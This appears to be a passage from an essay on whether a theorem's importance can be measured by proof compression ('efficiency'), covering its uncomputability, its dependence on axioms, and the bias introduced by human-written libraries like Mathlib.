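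Barkeshli and colleagues leave open whether a theorem stands out because of its place among all provable statements, its place in the mathematics people have developed so far, or purely human reasons such as social influence. They propose measuring a theorem's "efficiency", which is the total length of its shortest proof divided by the length of its statement. Fermat's Last Theorem should score highly, because its statement is short and all known proofs are long. But so might the value of a very distant digit of π, which is as easy to state and, as far as anyone knows, takes an enormous calculation to establish. They offer efficiency as only one possible ingredient of importance, and the π example suggests that it would not be enough on its own.

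Their measure is also impossible to compute if it ranges over all proofs in a rich formal system. Considering only proofs up to a certain depth makes it computable, but then the score depends on how far people or machines have looked. The score can also depend on the axioms. For some pairs of systems that prove the same statements of a certain kind, translating proofs between them makes the proofs only moderately longer, but for other pairs the increase is so fast that no computer program can calculate a limit on it.

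So compression would be independent of human mathematics only in a form that nobody can calculate. Anyone who measures it today has to choose a library, and a definition may shorten proofs in Mathlib partly because people wrote Mathlib with similar definitions in mind. Researchers could reduce this problem by testing the same definition on proofs from several sources, including long machine-written ones. The Riemann archive would be useful because no human proof guided it, although people chose the theorem and Claude learned from human mathematics.
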